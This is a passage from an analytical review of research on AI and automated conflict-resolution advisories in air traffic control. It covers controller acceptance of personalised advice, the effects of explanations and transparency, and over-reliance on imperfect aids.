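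Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, in an average of 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9. Since the same controllers saw both kinds of advisory and every solution worked, this is good evidence that controllers are more likely to accept an advisory because it matches their own solution.

Busy traffic had almost as large an effect. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suspects that controllers did not fully evaluate the advice under time pressure. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean either that the advice suits controllers or that they are too busy to check it, and a provider cannot tell which from the rate alone.

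Some advisories took effect only if the controller accepted them, while others took effect unless she vetoed them. Controllers had 15 seconds to respond and seldom let the time run out, so the difference rarely mattered. The researchers found that it had no effect and pooled the data from both types.

The percentages themselves would probably differ in a working sector. The simulation ran at four times real speed, had no wind and kept every aircraft at flight level 290. The researchers also told controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. They encouraged controllers to look for a solution they preferred, and there was no penalty for rejecting a safe advisory.

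### Why they rejected their own solutions

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 advisories that repeated their own solutions, or a quarter. TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives 61 rejections. With either figure, these controllers would still have rejected many advisories from a system that copied their solutions perfectly.

Controllers might reject a recommended solution because they are inconsistent in how they solve conflicts, because they distrust advice they think comes from a machine, or because the display doesn't show them why the solution makes sense. Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined these three explanations in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* in 2015, with fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of whom were trainees.

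To measure consistency, fourteen controllers each solved the same right-angle conflict four times. How consistent they were depended on what counted as the same solution. Seven consistently turned the aircraft they were working with behind the other, four consistently turned it in front, and three did each twice. But only three of the fourteen consistently turned the same aircraft to the right.

The thesis combines these data with those from the original experiment and similarly concludes that controllers tend to repeat their broad strategy, such as passing behind or moving both aircraft, but vary in the direction and size of the turn.

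Controllers' stated preferences did not reliably match how they solved the conflict. Seven of the fourteen consistently solved it so that one particular aircraft went behind the other. When the researchers asked how they would prefer to solve it, nobody described that solution and four described the reverse.

A controller may therefore not have wanted an exact copy of her own solution from three weeks earlier. The thesis describes the copies as exact replays, but according to the follow-up paper, the original experiment mixed exact copies with averages of a controller's repeated solutions.

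The test was too small to establish whether controllers distrust machines. The researchers told five experienced controllers that some advisories came from a human controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 out of 20 advisories. They rated those attributed to a human slightly higher, although the solutions were the same. Two controllers reported accepting advisories they disagreed with, which is another reason not to treat acceptance as agreement.

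The nine trainees found the more detailed of two versions of the display easier to understand, but they accepted advisories equally often with both. They accepted 14 of the 18 advisories that matched their own style and 12 of the 18 that did not. Westin and colleagues say this replicates the MUFASA result, but the difference of two advisories was not statistically significant and is too small to add much support for it.

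The most likely reason controllers rejected the replays is still that they were inconsistent, but nobody has directly shown that the replays they rejected were of conflicts they had solved differently on different occasions.

### MAHALO: personal, group and optimised advice

The MUFASA researchers could match a recommendation to the controller's own solution because they already had that solution. A tool in real use has to predict it. MAHALO, the project that put its advisories in the ordinary clearance menu, aimed to predict it with machine learning.

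*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for 32 of the 34 controllers who took part, excluding two whose data were faulty. Eighteen were in Italy and averaged 21 years of experience, and fourteen were in Sweden and averaged about 16.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, six repetitions of six scenarios. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a software agent that handled routine work, such as accepting flights and clearing them to climb or descend, and issued a heading advisory when it found a conflict.

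The advisories came from three kinds of model. Personal advice followed the individual controller's habits. Group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions. For optimised advice, a learning agent tuned an existing conflict-solving algorithm to keep the aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible, regardless of anyone's preferences.

The display had three levels of transparency. The lowest showed only a line for the advised heading. The middle level added the Solution Space Diagram, and the highest added a text explanation that included the advisory's target CPA. Each controller completed eighteen runs, covering every combination of the three kinds of advice and three transparency levels in each of two conflicts, with crossing angles of 68 and 134 degrees.

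A controller could accept an advisory as given or nudge it, for example by adding 5 degrees to the heading. She could adjust it by turning the same aircraft the other way, or change it by giving that aircraft a new level instead. Only the Swedish controllers could reject it and work with the other aircraft.

The team had planned to train a separate neural network for each controller, but 36 solutions per person, six for each conflict, were too few for the networks to learn reliably. They instead built the personal models synthetically, from consistent patterns in how each controller solved repeats of the same conflict. A few controllers were highly consistent, but most varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much, so their personal models were partly guesses.

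MAHALO provides only indirect evidence about machine learning that adapts to individuals, because it shows how controllers responded to researchers' best estimates of each controller's habits. The networks might have done better with more data, but a controller whose choices vary from day to day would still be hard to predict.

Controllers rated their agreement with each advisory from 0 to 100, and the ratings differed considerably between sites and conflicts.

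| Site and crossing angle | CPA the optimised advice aimed for | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | 6.6 miles | Optimised above personal and group |
| Italy, 134 degrees | 7.7 miles | No overall difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised above group |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | 10.5 miles | Personal and group above optimised |

Personal advice did better than optimised advice in one of the four cases and worse in another. Controllers' responses to the advisories mostly matched their ratings. On the 68-degree conflict in Italy, they usually accepted optimised advisories as given and made small adjustments to the others. On average, they changed the target closest point of approach (CPA) by about half a mile for optimised advice and about a mile and a half for group and personal advice.

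On the same conflict in Sweden, controllers changed personal advice least, by 0.7 miles, and optimised advice most, by 2 miles, although the pairwise differences were not statistically significant. They responded faster to personal advice than to group advice. The project's official summary, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, fairly describes the effect of personalisation as "not in a uniform direction".

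### Why the two sites disagreed

The optimised advice differed between the two sites, where the team had given the learning agent different options for how far ahead to look and how much separation to aim for. In Italy, the agent advised a turn of about 15 degrees at 20 seconds into the scenario. In Sweden, it gave its advice later, at 96 to 114 seconds, and aimed for more than 10 miles of separation.

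The Italian version is like the early 15-degree turn in the worked conflict. The Swedish version starts later and aims for more separation than the 20-degree turn provides, so it needs a much larger turn. Its target of twice the legal minimum also fits poorly with the aim of keeping aircraft close to their routes. Swedish controllers may have disliked these particular advisories rather than optimised advice in general.

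The personal advice was also unreliable. On the 68-degree conflict in Italy, controllers rated the optimised advisories as more similar to their own solutions than the personal advisories were. The personal models evidently didn't capture these controllers' preferences, so their poor result there is weak evidence against personal advice that does.

The Swedish group model also learned from both Italian and Swedish solutions, whereas the Italian one learned only from Italian solutions. Only the Swedish controllers had the option to reject. With so many differences, the data cannot show whether controllers in the two countries prefer different solutions.

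Westin and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they looked at how much separation each controller preferred. They averaged the separation each controller had achieved in the manual runs, then split the controllers at each site into halves, one closer to the optimised advice's target separation and one farther from it.

In Sweden, the optimised advice for the 134-degree conflict aimed for a separation of 10.5 miles, and both halves of the controllers reduced it. With the full text explanation on the screen, the typical controller in the closer half changed the separation by about 1 mile, and the typical controller in the farther half changed it by more than 3 miles. On the same conflict in Italy, the typical controller in the closer half left the separation unchanged, while in the farther half the typical change was 2.6 miles.

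On the 68-degree conflict in Italy, however, when only the heading line was shown, the farther half agreed more with the optimised advice than the closer half did.

The analysis is exploratory, because the researchers decided to split the groups after noticing that controllers' average separations tended to fall into two clusters. Each half had only seven or nine people. With seven measures, four combinations of site and conflict, and three displays, 84 comparisons were possible, and about four would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The paper reports eleven that passed, ten of them in the expected direction. The measures overlap, so these results are not independent, but preferred separation probably does affect how controllers respond.

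### What transparency changed

The team found no significant main effect of transparency at either site. They had expected controllers to respond better to advisories when the display gave them more information, but the slight trend ran in the opposite direction.

Controllers' separation preferences may explain this. Suppose a controller who likes about 10 miles sees only a line showing a 15-degree turn, which looks reasonable, so she accepts it. If she also reads that the solution is designed to give 7.4 miles, she sees that this is less than she wants and adds 5 degrees. A colleague who likes 7 miles reads the same text and is reassured. The text helps both controllers, but their responses cancel out in the average.

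The data partly fit this account. As transparency increased, controllers in the closer half responded to optimised advice about as well as before or better, while those in the farther half generally responded less well. The 134-degree conflict in Sweden was an exception. In Italy, the same conflict produced a separate interaction that is harder to explain, in which more transparency raised agreement with group advice but lowered agreement with personal and optimised advice.

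If this account is right, acceptance is a poor measure of how good an explanation is. CORDIS uses the hypothetical case of a system that gives bad advice, where a good explanation should lead controllers to accept less of that advice. A fairer test would measure whether explanations help controllers tell good advisories from bad ones, but MAHALO was not designed to vary whether the advice was right.

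The lack of a main effect does not prove that transparency makes no difference. With eighteen people at one site and fourteen at the other, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Controllers also saw each of the two conflicts nine times, so they may have learned little from the later explanations. The text focused on the target CPA and did not compare the advised solution with the one the controller would have preferred. The researchers suggest making that comparison as a next step.

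*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) draws a stronger conclusion from MAHALO, that transparency is not required as long as the system is "doing the right thing". But a controller cannot know whether it is doing so in a given case without some information about what its advice is meant to achieve. A controller who accepts familiar-looking advice without that information is relying on the system's past record.

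### Whether the results support personalisation

Controllers in MAHALO clearly agreed more with personalised advice than with optimised advice on only one conflict, the 134-degree one in Sweden, where the optimised advice was late and aimed for an unusually large separation. On the 68-degree conflict in Italy, they agreed more with the optimised advice. These results do not support Westin and colleagues' general conclusion that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable and easier to work with.

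A narrower and more convincing claim is that controllers respond well to advice that resembles what they would have done, whatever produced it. The Italian result fits this claim even though personal advice did worse, because controllers agreed most with the advisories they rated as most like their own solutions. However, they gave both ratings together, just after responding, so a controller who liked an advisory may have scored it high on both.

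MUFASA is stronger evidence because it determined which advisories matched before the controllers saw them. It shows that a match helps, at least among fairly junior controllers in a simplified simulation. MAHALO shows that a match is hard to achieve, even with experienced controllers and 36 recorded solutions per person.

Cocchioni and colleagues also say that tailoring advice to a group's preferences brings no added benefit. This seems inconsistent with the results for the 134-degree conflict in Sweden, where controllers agreed with group advice more than with optimised advice. On the other Swedish conflict, they agreed with group advice least. The evidence is too mixed to rule out group advice, which also has the practical advantage of needing less data from each controller.

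### Copying habits and missing better solutions

Even a perfect personal model might be the wrong thing to build. Westin and colleagues acknowledge in the paper on the Swedish follow-up that a system that copies a controller's habits will sometimes copy her mistakes. If she tends to resolve conflicts late, a personal system might wait until the aircraft in the worked conflict were 20 miles from the crossing point and then advise a 30-degree turn. She would probably accept, since she would have done the same. Turning 15 degrees at 40 miles would have produced the same separation and left twice as long to correct a misheard clearance.

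Advice that matches a controller's habits is a weak check on her judgement, because it is likely to be wrong when she is. Westin treats this partly as an ethical problem, because personalised systems can win acceptance and trust whether or not they perform well. He warns against personalising safety-critical systems just because the technology allows it. Personalisation also makes handovers harder, because a controller who takes over a sector with traffic arranged to a colleague's taste has to work out what the colleague was doing.

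The objection is weaker than it looks because it assumes someone can say which solution is better. When two solutions provide the same separation for the same work, the one with the shorter route is better. But choosing 20 degrees over 15 in the worked conflict means accepting a longer detour for a larger margin, and no formula determines how much margin a controller should want when she has a dozen other aircraft to watch. The optimised advice in Sweden was optimal only for the goals and options its designers had given it.

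Advice that matches the controller's own plan may also reduce the work of comparing the two, which CORDIS counts as an additional task. In MUFASA, though, matching advice saved only about a second on average, and controllers still need to check it. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that MAHALO's controllers were open to using the system but reluctant to accept every solution without inspecting it first.

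It is not known how much efficiency is lost by personalising advice. MAHALO measured controllers' responses, ratings and workload, and their changes to the CPA, but not the extra distance flown. Cocchioni and colleagues accept that copying individual controllers could make the whole system less efficient, and recommend testing personalised tools against performance targets. They say the main objective should be to find the best solution, not to imitate the controller, and that a system should take the controller's preferences into account where it can and explain any recommendation that goes against them.

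One way to combine the two aims is to change the balance over time. In the follow-up paper, Westin and colleagues suggest that a new tool could match the controller closely at first, then move away from her habits as she comes to trust it, so that she gradually learns to use better solutions. This might work, but it would rely on trust she formed when the tool's advice matched her own solutions to get her to accept advice she might once have questioned. A provider should at least tell controllers that the advice is changing.

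The MAHALO researchers propose a simpler approach, in which the controller would set certain preferences, most obviously the separation she wants, and the system would optimise within them. If she asked for 9 miles in the conflict from the worked example, the system could advise a turn of about 18 degrees or look for a more efficient solution with the other aircraft. This approach fits the evidence better than imitating everything she does, because preferred separation was the clearest pattern in the data and controllers are often inconsistent about the details.

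Neither project tested such a design, and an adjustable margin would not suit every controller. MAHALO's advisories always solved the conflict by moving one aircraft, but four of the fourteen controllers in the Swedish follow-up turned both. CORDIS warns that advisories like these could push controllers towards one-aircraft solutions. Adjusting the margin would not remove that pressure for a controller who prefers to share the detour between two aircraft.

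## What explanations change in controllers' decisions

A controller who sees only "turn right 15 degrees" has to work out the reason for the turn herself. An explanation can save her some of that work, for example by showing which aircraft the turn avoids. Some designers add explanations to get controllers to accept more of the advice, others to help them understand the system, and others to help them tell good advice from bad. Researchers often report success at one of these aims as if they had achieved the others too.

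### More acceptance or better choices

Suppose a system gives a controller 100 advisories, of which 90 are sound and 10 would leave two aircraft too close together. With no explanation, she accepts 80 of the sound ones and 6 of the bad ones. With a persuasive display, she accepts 88 and 9, so her acceptance rate rises from 86% to 97% and three more bad clearances reach pilots. With a display that exposed the system's mistakes, she might accept 80 sound advisories and only 1 bad one. The sector would then be safer, even though her acceptance rate would be only 81%.

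Only better choices by controllers improve safety directly. Understanding the system can help them choose better, but a controller may know exactly how it ranks its solutions and still miss that it has left out an aircraft. Acceptance is easier to observe. TAPAS, an EU project on explainable AI, tested its displays with controllers for a week on flow management and conflict resolution. The CORDIS summary reports "impressive user acceptance", which bodes well for the tool's adoption but doesn't show whether the controllers accepted the right advice.

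Psychologists separate the two with a pair of measures. Let H be the share of correct advice that a person accepts and F the share of wrong advice that she accepts. The function z turns each share into a position on the standard normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A larger d′ means the controller distinguishes better between good and bad advice, and a more negative c means she is more inclined to accept advice of either kind. In the example, d′ is about 1.0 with no explanation, 0.7 with the persuasive display and 2.5 with the display that exposes mistakes.

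Researchers can calculate d′ only if some of the advice is wrong. In MAHALO, transparency had no significant overall effect on controllers' responses, but the researchers did not vary whether the advice was correct.

### What an explanation can show

The table uses the earlier example, in which two airliners are each 40 miles from the point where their tracks cross and the advisory is to turn the eastbound one 15 degrees to the right.

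| Kind of explanation | What the controller would see | A mistake it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and forbidden headings | The range of headings that keep the eastbound aircraft clear | A turn that only just avoids a forbidden heading |
| What the model used | The northbound aircraft's position and speed weighed most | Advice that depends on an aircraft that doesn't matter |
| Short text | "Passes behind, 7.4 miles" | A target that is too small for the conditions |
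| Alternatives considered | The turn beside a climb, or beside a later and larger turn | A better option that the system ranked low |
| Stated confidence | "90% confident" | None in particular |

None of these would reliably expose an error in the data, such as a turn that someone forgot to enter.

"Heat map" can mean a radar picture coloured to show where aircraft can safely go, or a display coloured to show which inputs influenced the model's output. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) discusses two common techniques for measuring that influence, SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the inputs, while LIME fits a simple model that approximates the complicated one around a single case.

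*Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation* (2025) uses a related method, in which a model's "attention scores" indicate how strongly each aircraft influences the others. The researchers validated it on surveillance data from the airspace around Incheon airport in South Korea. The validation supports the claim that the scores identify influential aircraft, but a controller also needs to know whether the model weighted those aircraft correctly.

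### Three displays for experts and students

*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) compared three displays for the EU project ARTIMATION. Eleven experts and ten students took part (the abstract swaps the numbers). Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The students were about to leave for their first control centres.

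A genetic algorithm produced the advice. It starts with many candidate sets of trajectories for the aircraft involved and scores each set on how long any conflict lasts, how far the aircraft fly and how many turns the controller has to order. It then keeps mostly the best sets, combines and alters them, and repeats the process.

The "black box" display showed only the resulting trajectories, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map added green areas where the algorithm had found safe trajectories and red areas where it had found conflicts. The storyboard showed the solution as a series of pictures, along with a less efficient alternative and a "limit solution" for a controller who did not act straight away.

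For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they wanted and answered questions. Each person did this with three conflicts per display, and the first was a warm-up.

All eleven experts preferred the black box, as did six of the ten students. Three students chose the heat map and one the storyboard. Experts rated the black box significantly more acceptable than either explanation, while students' acceptability ratings did not differ significantly among the three displays. Trust was about the same for all three, though students trusted the advice more than experts did.

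The explanations don't seem to have helped participants understand the algorithm's solutions much. Whichever display they had, participants rated their understanding of why the algorithm had generated the solution at an average of 4.2 to 4.3 out of 5 on easy conflicts and 3.4 on hard ones. The decimals in the published table fit nine respondents better than all 21, so these averages may leave out more than half the participants.

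In the debriefings, the experts objected that the extra material slowed them down when they compared the proposal with a solution they already had, and that the coloured areas could hide information on the radar. Some also disliked the algorithm's tendency to move few aircraft, because they would sometimes move several to avoid penalising one flight too heavily.

Participants who liked the heat map said it let them find their own solution, such as one that avoided turbulence the algorithm had not considered. This is closer to judging the advice than to being persuaded by it. But some participants, mostly students, began to doubt their own solution when the algorithm proposed a different one, which could delay a controller who already had a sound plan.

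The experiment somewhat favoured the black box, because it resembled tools the experts already knew and they had little training on the others. Participants also handled one conflict at a time, without a sector to run. Hurter and colleagues did not compare responses to good and bad proposals, so their results are about preference and understanding.

### The same heat map with the opposite result

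*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) evidently analyses the same experiment. The numbers, ages and jobs of the participants match, as does the simulator, at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The paper compares only the black box and the heat map.

The researchers measured workload with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. Their workload index divides theta activity at the front of the head, which rises with mental effort, by alpha activity further back, which falls with it. They used a second EEG index as a sign of whether people were drawn to the tool or put off by it.

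| Measure | Heat map compared with black box | Students compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| EEG workload | Lower (p = 0.034) | No significant difference |
| Willingness to use | Higher, according to Cartocci and colleagues (p = 0.048) | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Expected effect on work performance | No significant difference (p = 0.62) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| EEG index of attraction | No significant difference (p = 0.07) | No significant difference (p = 0.09) |

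The result for willingness to use is hard to believe. It combines answers to two questions, about wanting to use the tool later and liking its interface. Hurter and colleagues combined the same two questions and found the black box significantly more acceptable than the heat map. In the debriefings, 17 of the 21 participants preferred the black box, and Cartocci and colleagues themselves write that the experts favoured it. The project's data are public, so someone could check which analysis is right. Until then, the result is poor evidence that heat maps make controllers more willing to use a tool.

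The workload result does not have this problem, but the effect was small. Display choice accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the index, while differences between people accounted for most of it. A lower reading could mean that the heat map made the problem easier, or that people put less effort into checking the solution.

Cartocci and colleagues suggest that such displays could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but they acknowledge that they have no data on speed, accuracy or errors. The display's boundary between green and red, set at 7 miles, might also affect accuracy, because a legal trajectory that kept two aircraft 6 miles apart would appear in red.

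### Students choosing uninhabited vehicles

The studies that measured whether people could tell good advice from bad tested students and other novices, not controllers. Psychologists, mainly at the University of Western Australia, asked them to choose uninhabited vehicles for imaginary missions.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates completed 200 missions each. For each mission, they had 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Rain and other factors changed these values. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

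With low transparency, the adviser's display showed the weight of each criterion. With high transparency, it also showed the calculation, including which factors the adviser had used. If the adviser had left out the rain, its chart had no rain symbol, so an attentive student could see the mistake.

| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
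| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

The adviser was right on 75 out of 100 missions. High transparency led students to accept about four more of the 75 correct recommendations, but the number of wrong ones they accepted stayed at about seven out of 25. They had become better at telling good advice from bad but also more inclined to agree, and for wrong advice the two changes roughly cancelled out. The unchanged figure would matter most to a controller, because an explanation should help her catch wrong advice.

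The adviser improved the students' accuracy only slightly, if at all. Before they had it, they got about 83% of 20 practice missions right by hand. With it, they got about 83% right under low transparency and 87% under high transparency. The comparison is rough and, if anything, overstates the adviser's benefit, because the students did the practice missions first, while they were still learning.

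Tatasciore and colleagues also gave 67 of the students a confidence label for each recommendation. The students knew that "highly confident" meant the adviser was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" meant it was right 60% of the time. Overall, the labels had no significant effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, and did not make the more transparent display more useful.

The confidence labels affected how much the students relied on the adviser but did not help them see which recommendations were wrong. When the adviser was labelled highly confident, the students accepted 91% of its correct recommendations and rejected 64% of its wrong ones. When it was labelled somewhat confident, they accepted 87% and rejected 74%.

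Professionals can have the same difficulty. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots received advice about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less likely to follow its advice uncritically than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many disagreed with the advice whenever confidence was low, even though low-confidence advice was sometimes right.

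In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 novices automated advice that was correct either 65% or 90% of the time, with medium or high transparency. High transparency cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. It also raised from 88% to 94% the rate at which people both accepted correct advice and correctly judged the information behind it. Most of that gain was among those whose advice was correct 65% of the time.

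High transparency did not help people reject wrong advice. With the reliable adviser, they rejected 67% of wrong recommendations under medium transparency and 65% under high. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people stopped examining the extra information once the adviser had proved reliable, though they did not track where people looked. These percentages are imprecise because each person with the reliable adviser saw at most 12 wrong recommendations.

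Applying these numbers to a control room would be risky. The novices made one decision at a time, learned after each mission whether they had been right, and had no established professional habits. But even in a task simple enough to check, a display that showed the adviser's mistakes did little to stop people from accepting bad advice. Designers should not assume that a controller watching a dozen aircraft will do better.

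### What Project Bluebird's agents show

Project Bluebird's researchers are developing explanations based on how controllers already think about traffic. After discussions with controllers, the researchers chose to show which aircraft an agent treats as relevant to a selected flight, and the agent's plan for that flight if it makes one. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers thought aloud while watching two agents run a simulated sector.

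One agent, Hawk, follows rules and selects one clearance at a time. It marks any aircraft that risks losing separation with the selected aircraft. The other, Falcon, searches for the most efficient plan for each aircraft that enters the sector and identifies the traffic that affects it. It then adds the traffic that affects those aircraft, optimises the group together and draws the plans on the screen. Both agents list their recent clearances.

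The display helped controllers find faults. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the speed difference was only 12 knots, which a controller called "basically nothing". The faster aircraft would gain one mile every five minutes and take 25 minutes to cut a 10-mile gap to 5. A controller who can see that Hawk has flagged this pair has good reason to question any clearance it proposes for them.

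The controllers could not always work out the cause of a fault. For example, they saw that Hawk was keeping an aircraft on assigned headings when it could have gone back to its own navigation, but they did not understand why. Falcon, a more complicated agent, gave them complete plans. They valued these, but one said "it is a lot to interpret", and the extra information did not make Falcon easier to follow.

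Controllers sometimes lost trust in an agent as they watched it work. One described a growing "negativity" towards an agent that repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. This is bad for acceptance but may be good for sound judgement, because the controllers were noticing poor work. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust even a transparent, safe agent if its controlling falls below their standards.

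The findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues do not give the number of controllers or measure how many faults they caught with and without the display, and the controllers watched traffic they were not responsible for. Bluebird hopes to run a live shadow trial of a sector, according to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026). The trial could test how well the displays work with real traffic before an agent has any authority over it.

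In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation in August 2026, a Bluebird researcher proposes that an agent should always show which aircraft it is considering, and why. One controller he interviewed was interested in an AI assistant "if it can demonstrate to me why that's a good idea". Another remembered being nervous about conflict alert when it was new, then coming to trust it as experience taught him or her when its predictions were wrong. An explanation might speed up that learning but probably can't replace it.

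### When to explain

Aircraft keep moving while a controller reads an explanation, so the same turn achieves less separation. In the crossing example, a 15-degree turn gives a CPA of 7.4 miles if she orders it when each aircraft is 40 miles from the crossing point. If she first studies an explanation for 30 seconds, the CPA falls to about 6.6 miles. After a minute it falls to 5.9 miles, and she has lost more than half her margin above the 5-mile minimum. Thirty seconds and one minute were the shortest and longest viewing times in the Toulouse experiment.

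A controller reading an explanation also stops watching the rest of the sector. Participants in Toulouse worried about "cognitive tunnelling", which means concentrating on one problem and losing track of the others. Cartocci and colleagues prefer pictures to text partly because text can take up all of a controller's attention, but the experts found that the team's heat map could cause tunnelling too.

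Explanations sped up the novices working with uninhabited vehicles, which seems to contradict this. The difference may be that the novices had to compare the two vehicles on every mission, and the transparent display did some of the arithmetic for them. An experienced controller often has a solution before the advice arrives, so an explanation gives her more to read. An explanation is most likely to save time when she would otherwise have to work out the same thing herself, as in a conflict with several aircraft.

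One answer is to explain on request. Participants in Toulouse generally wanted to call up the tools when they needed them, and controllers in the CODA project wanted brief reasons on demand. Fennedy and colleagues (2025), cited by Cartocci and colleagues, found explanations most valuable when a controller disagrees with an advisory or has to document her decision. When the advice matches what she expected, an explanation may only add to her workload.

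But a controller asks for reasons only when she suspects something. If a bad advisory looks like her own solution, or she is too busy to question it, she will not ask. This is a reason to keep one small cue on the screen at all times, such as Bluebird's marking of relevant aircraft, and to show the full plan and the alternatives only when she wants them. She could then notice at a glance that the agent had left out an aircraft she was worried about.

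Longer explanations fit better into training and review. Kent and colleagues built a replay for Mallard that links each conflict to the strategy the agent chose and the changes it made to the plan. After a simulation, instructors and controllers can move back and forth through the replay and judge whether an expert would have done the same.

Hurter and colleagues go further and recommend leaving out explanations when a controller has to decide quickly. They suggest that controllers could learn how the algorithm works from the more detailed displays in training, then use a plainer one at work. This is plausible, but it comes from participants' opinions, and the experiment did not test it. Two participants also warned that trainees who see the AI's solutions too early might copy them before developing their own strategies. Training can only teach controllers what mistakes a system tends to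 make, so they still need a way to tell, within a few seconds, whether its current recommendation is wrong.

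## Over-reliance and under-reliance: wrong advice, missed conflicts and false alarms

A controller's tools can give her a wrong advisory, warn her of a conflict that doesn't exist, or show nothing while two aircraft converge. In each case she has to notice the error herself, usually while she is busy with other traffic. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from studies of conflict probes and alerts, which controllers have used for decades, and of simulated tools that recommend solutions.

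### The four outcomes

An advisory is either right or wrong, and the controller either follows it or rejects it.

| | Advisory is right | Advisory is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Controller follows it | Correct acceptance | Over-reliance |
| Controller rejects it | Under-reliance | Correct rejection |

"Wrong" here means the advisory would leave two aircraft too close together. The table is a little unfair to controllers who reject a safe advisory because they have a better solution, as many did in MUFASA and MAHALO.

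Alerts fit the same table if the absence of an alert counts as advice that nothing is wrong. Strictly speaking, a controller who turns an aircraft because of a false alert is also over-relying, though the mistake may cause nothing worse than a detour.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 advisories and 50 of them are wrong. The table compares three controllers.

| Controller | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions | Wrong advisories followed | Good advisories rejected |
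|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 95.0% | 50 | 0 |
| Checks, and catches 30 errors | 93.2% | 94.2% | 20 | 38 |
| Rejects 68 at random | 93.2% | 88.8% | 47 | 65 |

The controller who accepts everything makes the most correct decisions but lets through the most errors. The controller who checks makes slightly fewer correct decisions but lets 30 fewer wrong clearances reach pilots. The controller who rejects at random has the same acceptance rate as the one who checks but stops only three errors. A provider that measures only accuracy or acceptance rates would miss the over-reliance, so it needs to count the wrong advisories that controllers follow.

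The controller who checks prevents 30 wrong clearances but makes 38 needless rejections as a result. Checking is worthwhile if a wrong clearance is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a needless rejection. In a sector, a wrong clearance is usually far worse than that, since a needless rejection mostly means some lost time and perhaps a longer route.

A controller's accuracy in accepting or rejecting advisories becomes a more misleading measure as the system improves. If only 5 of 1,000 advisories are wrong, a controller who accepts everything is right 99.5% of the time. A controller who catches 60% of errors and rejects 4% of good advice stops three errors, rejects 40 good advisories and is right 95.8% of the time. A manager who judged them by accuracy alone would discourage the checking that stopped those three errors.

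### Controllers with an imperfect conflict aid

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of "Free Flight", a concept in which pilots share decisions that controllers now make alone. The controllers had an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. In one experiment, a reliable aid improved their performance and reduced their workload. In the other, the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

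This evidence is important because it comes from working professionals, whose experience evidently did not keep them from missing a conflict they were better at finding without the aid. But the result concerns only one conflict, and the aid may still have helped with the rest of the traffic. The problem may also be larger under Free Flight, because controllers who don't set the routes have less of a plan to compare with the display.

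Experiments on rare failures tend to produce imprecise estimates. A failure surprises people only if they have seen few or none before, so researchers may get just one useful observation from each participant. If 20 controllers took part and 6 missed the failure, the miss rate would be 30%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 54%.

### When the recommended solution is wrong

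A conflict aid points out a problem, while a resolution aid also proposes a solution. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2016), in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, tested resolution advice with 24 people, half in medium traffic and half in heavy traffic. Each person worked under four conditions: manually, with a reliable aid, and with two versions of an unreliable aid. The unreliable versions differed in how much time participants had before a secondary conflict.

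The aid improved performance and reduced workload at both traffic levels, even when it was unreliable. Participants trusted the unreliable aid less but depended on it just as much. A provider therefore can't use a trust questionnaire to find out whether controllers over-rely on a tool.

In a talk at NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) pooled two of Trapsilawati's experiments and looked only at the aid's first failure. The 48 participants all had some experience of air traffic control, though not necessarily a licence. They handled several blocks of traffic with an aid that was always right before it recommended a manoeuvre that would resolve the original conflict but send the aircraft towards another. In the earlier worked example, this would be like descending the northbound airliner to flight level 340 when a third aircraft was already crossing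 at that level.

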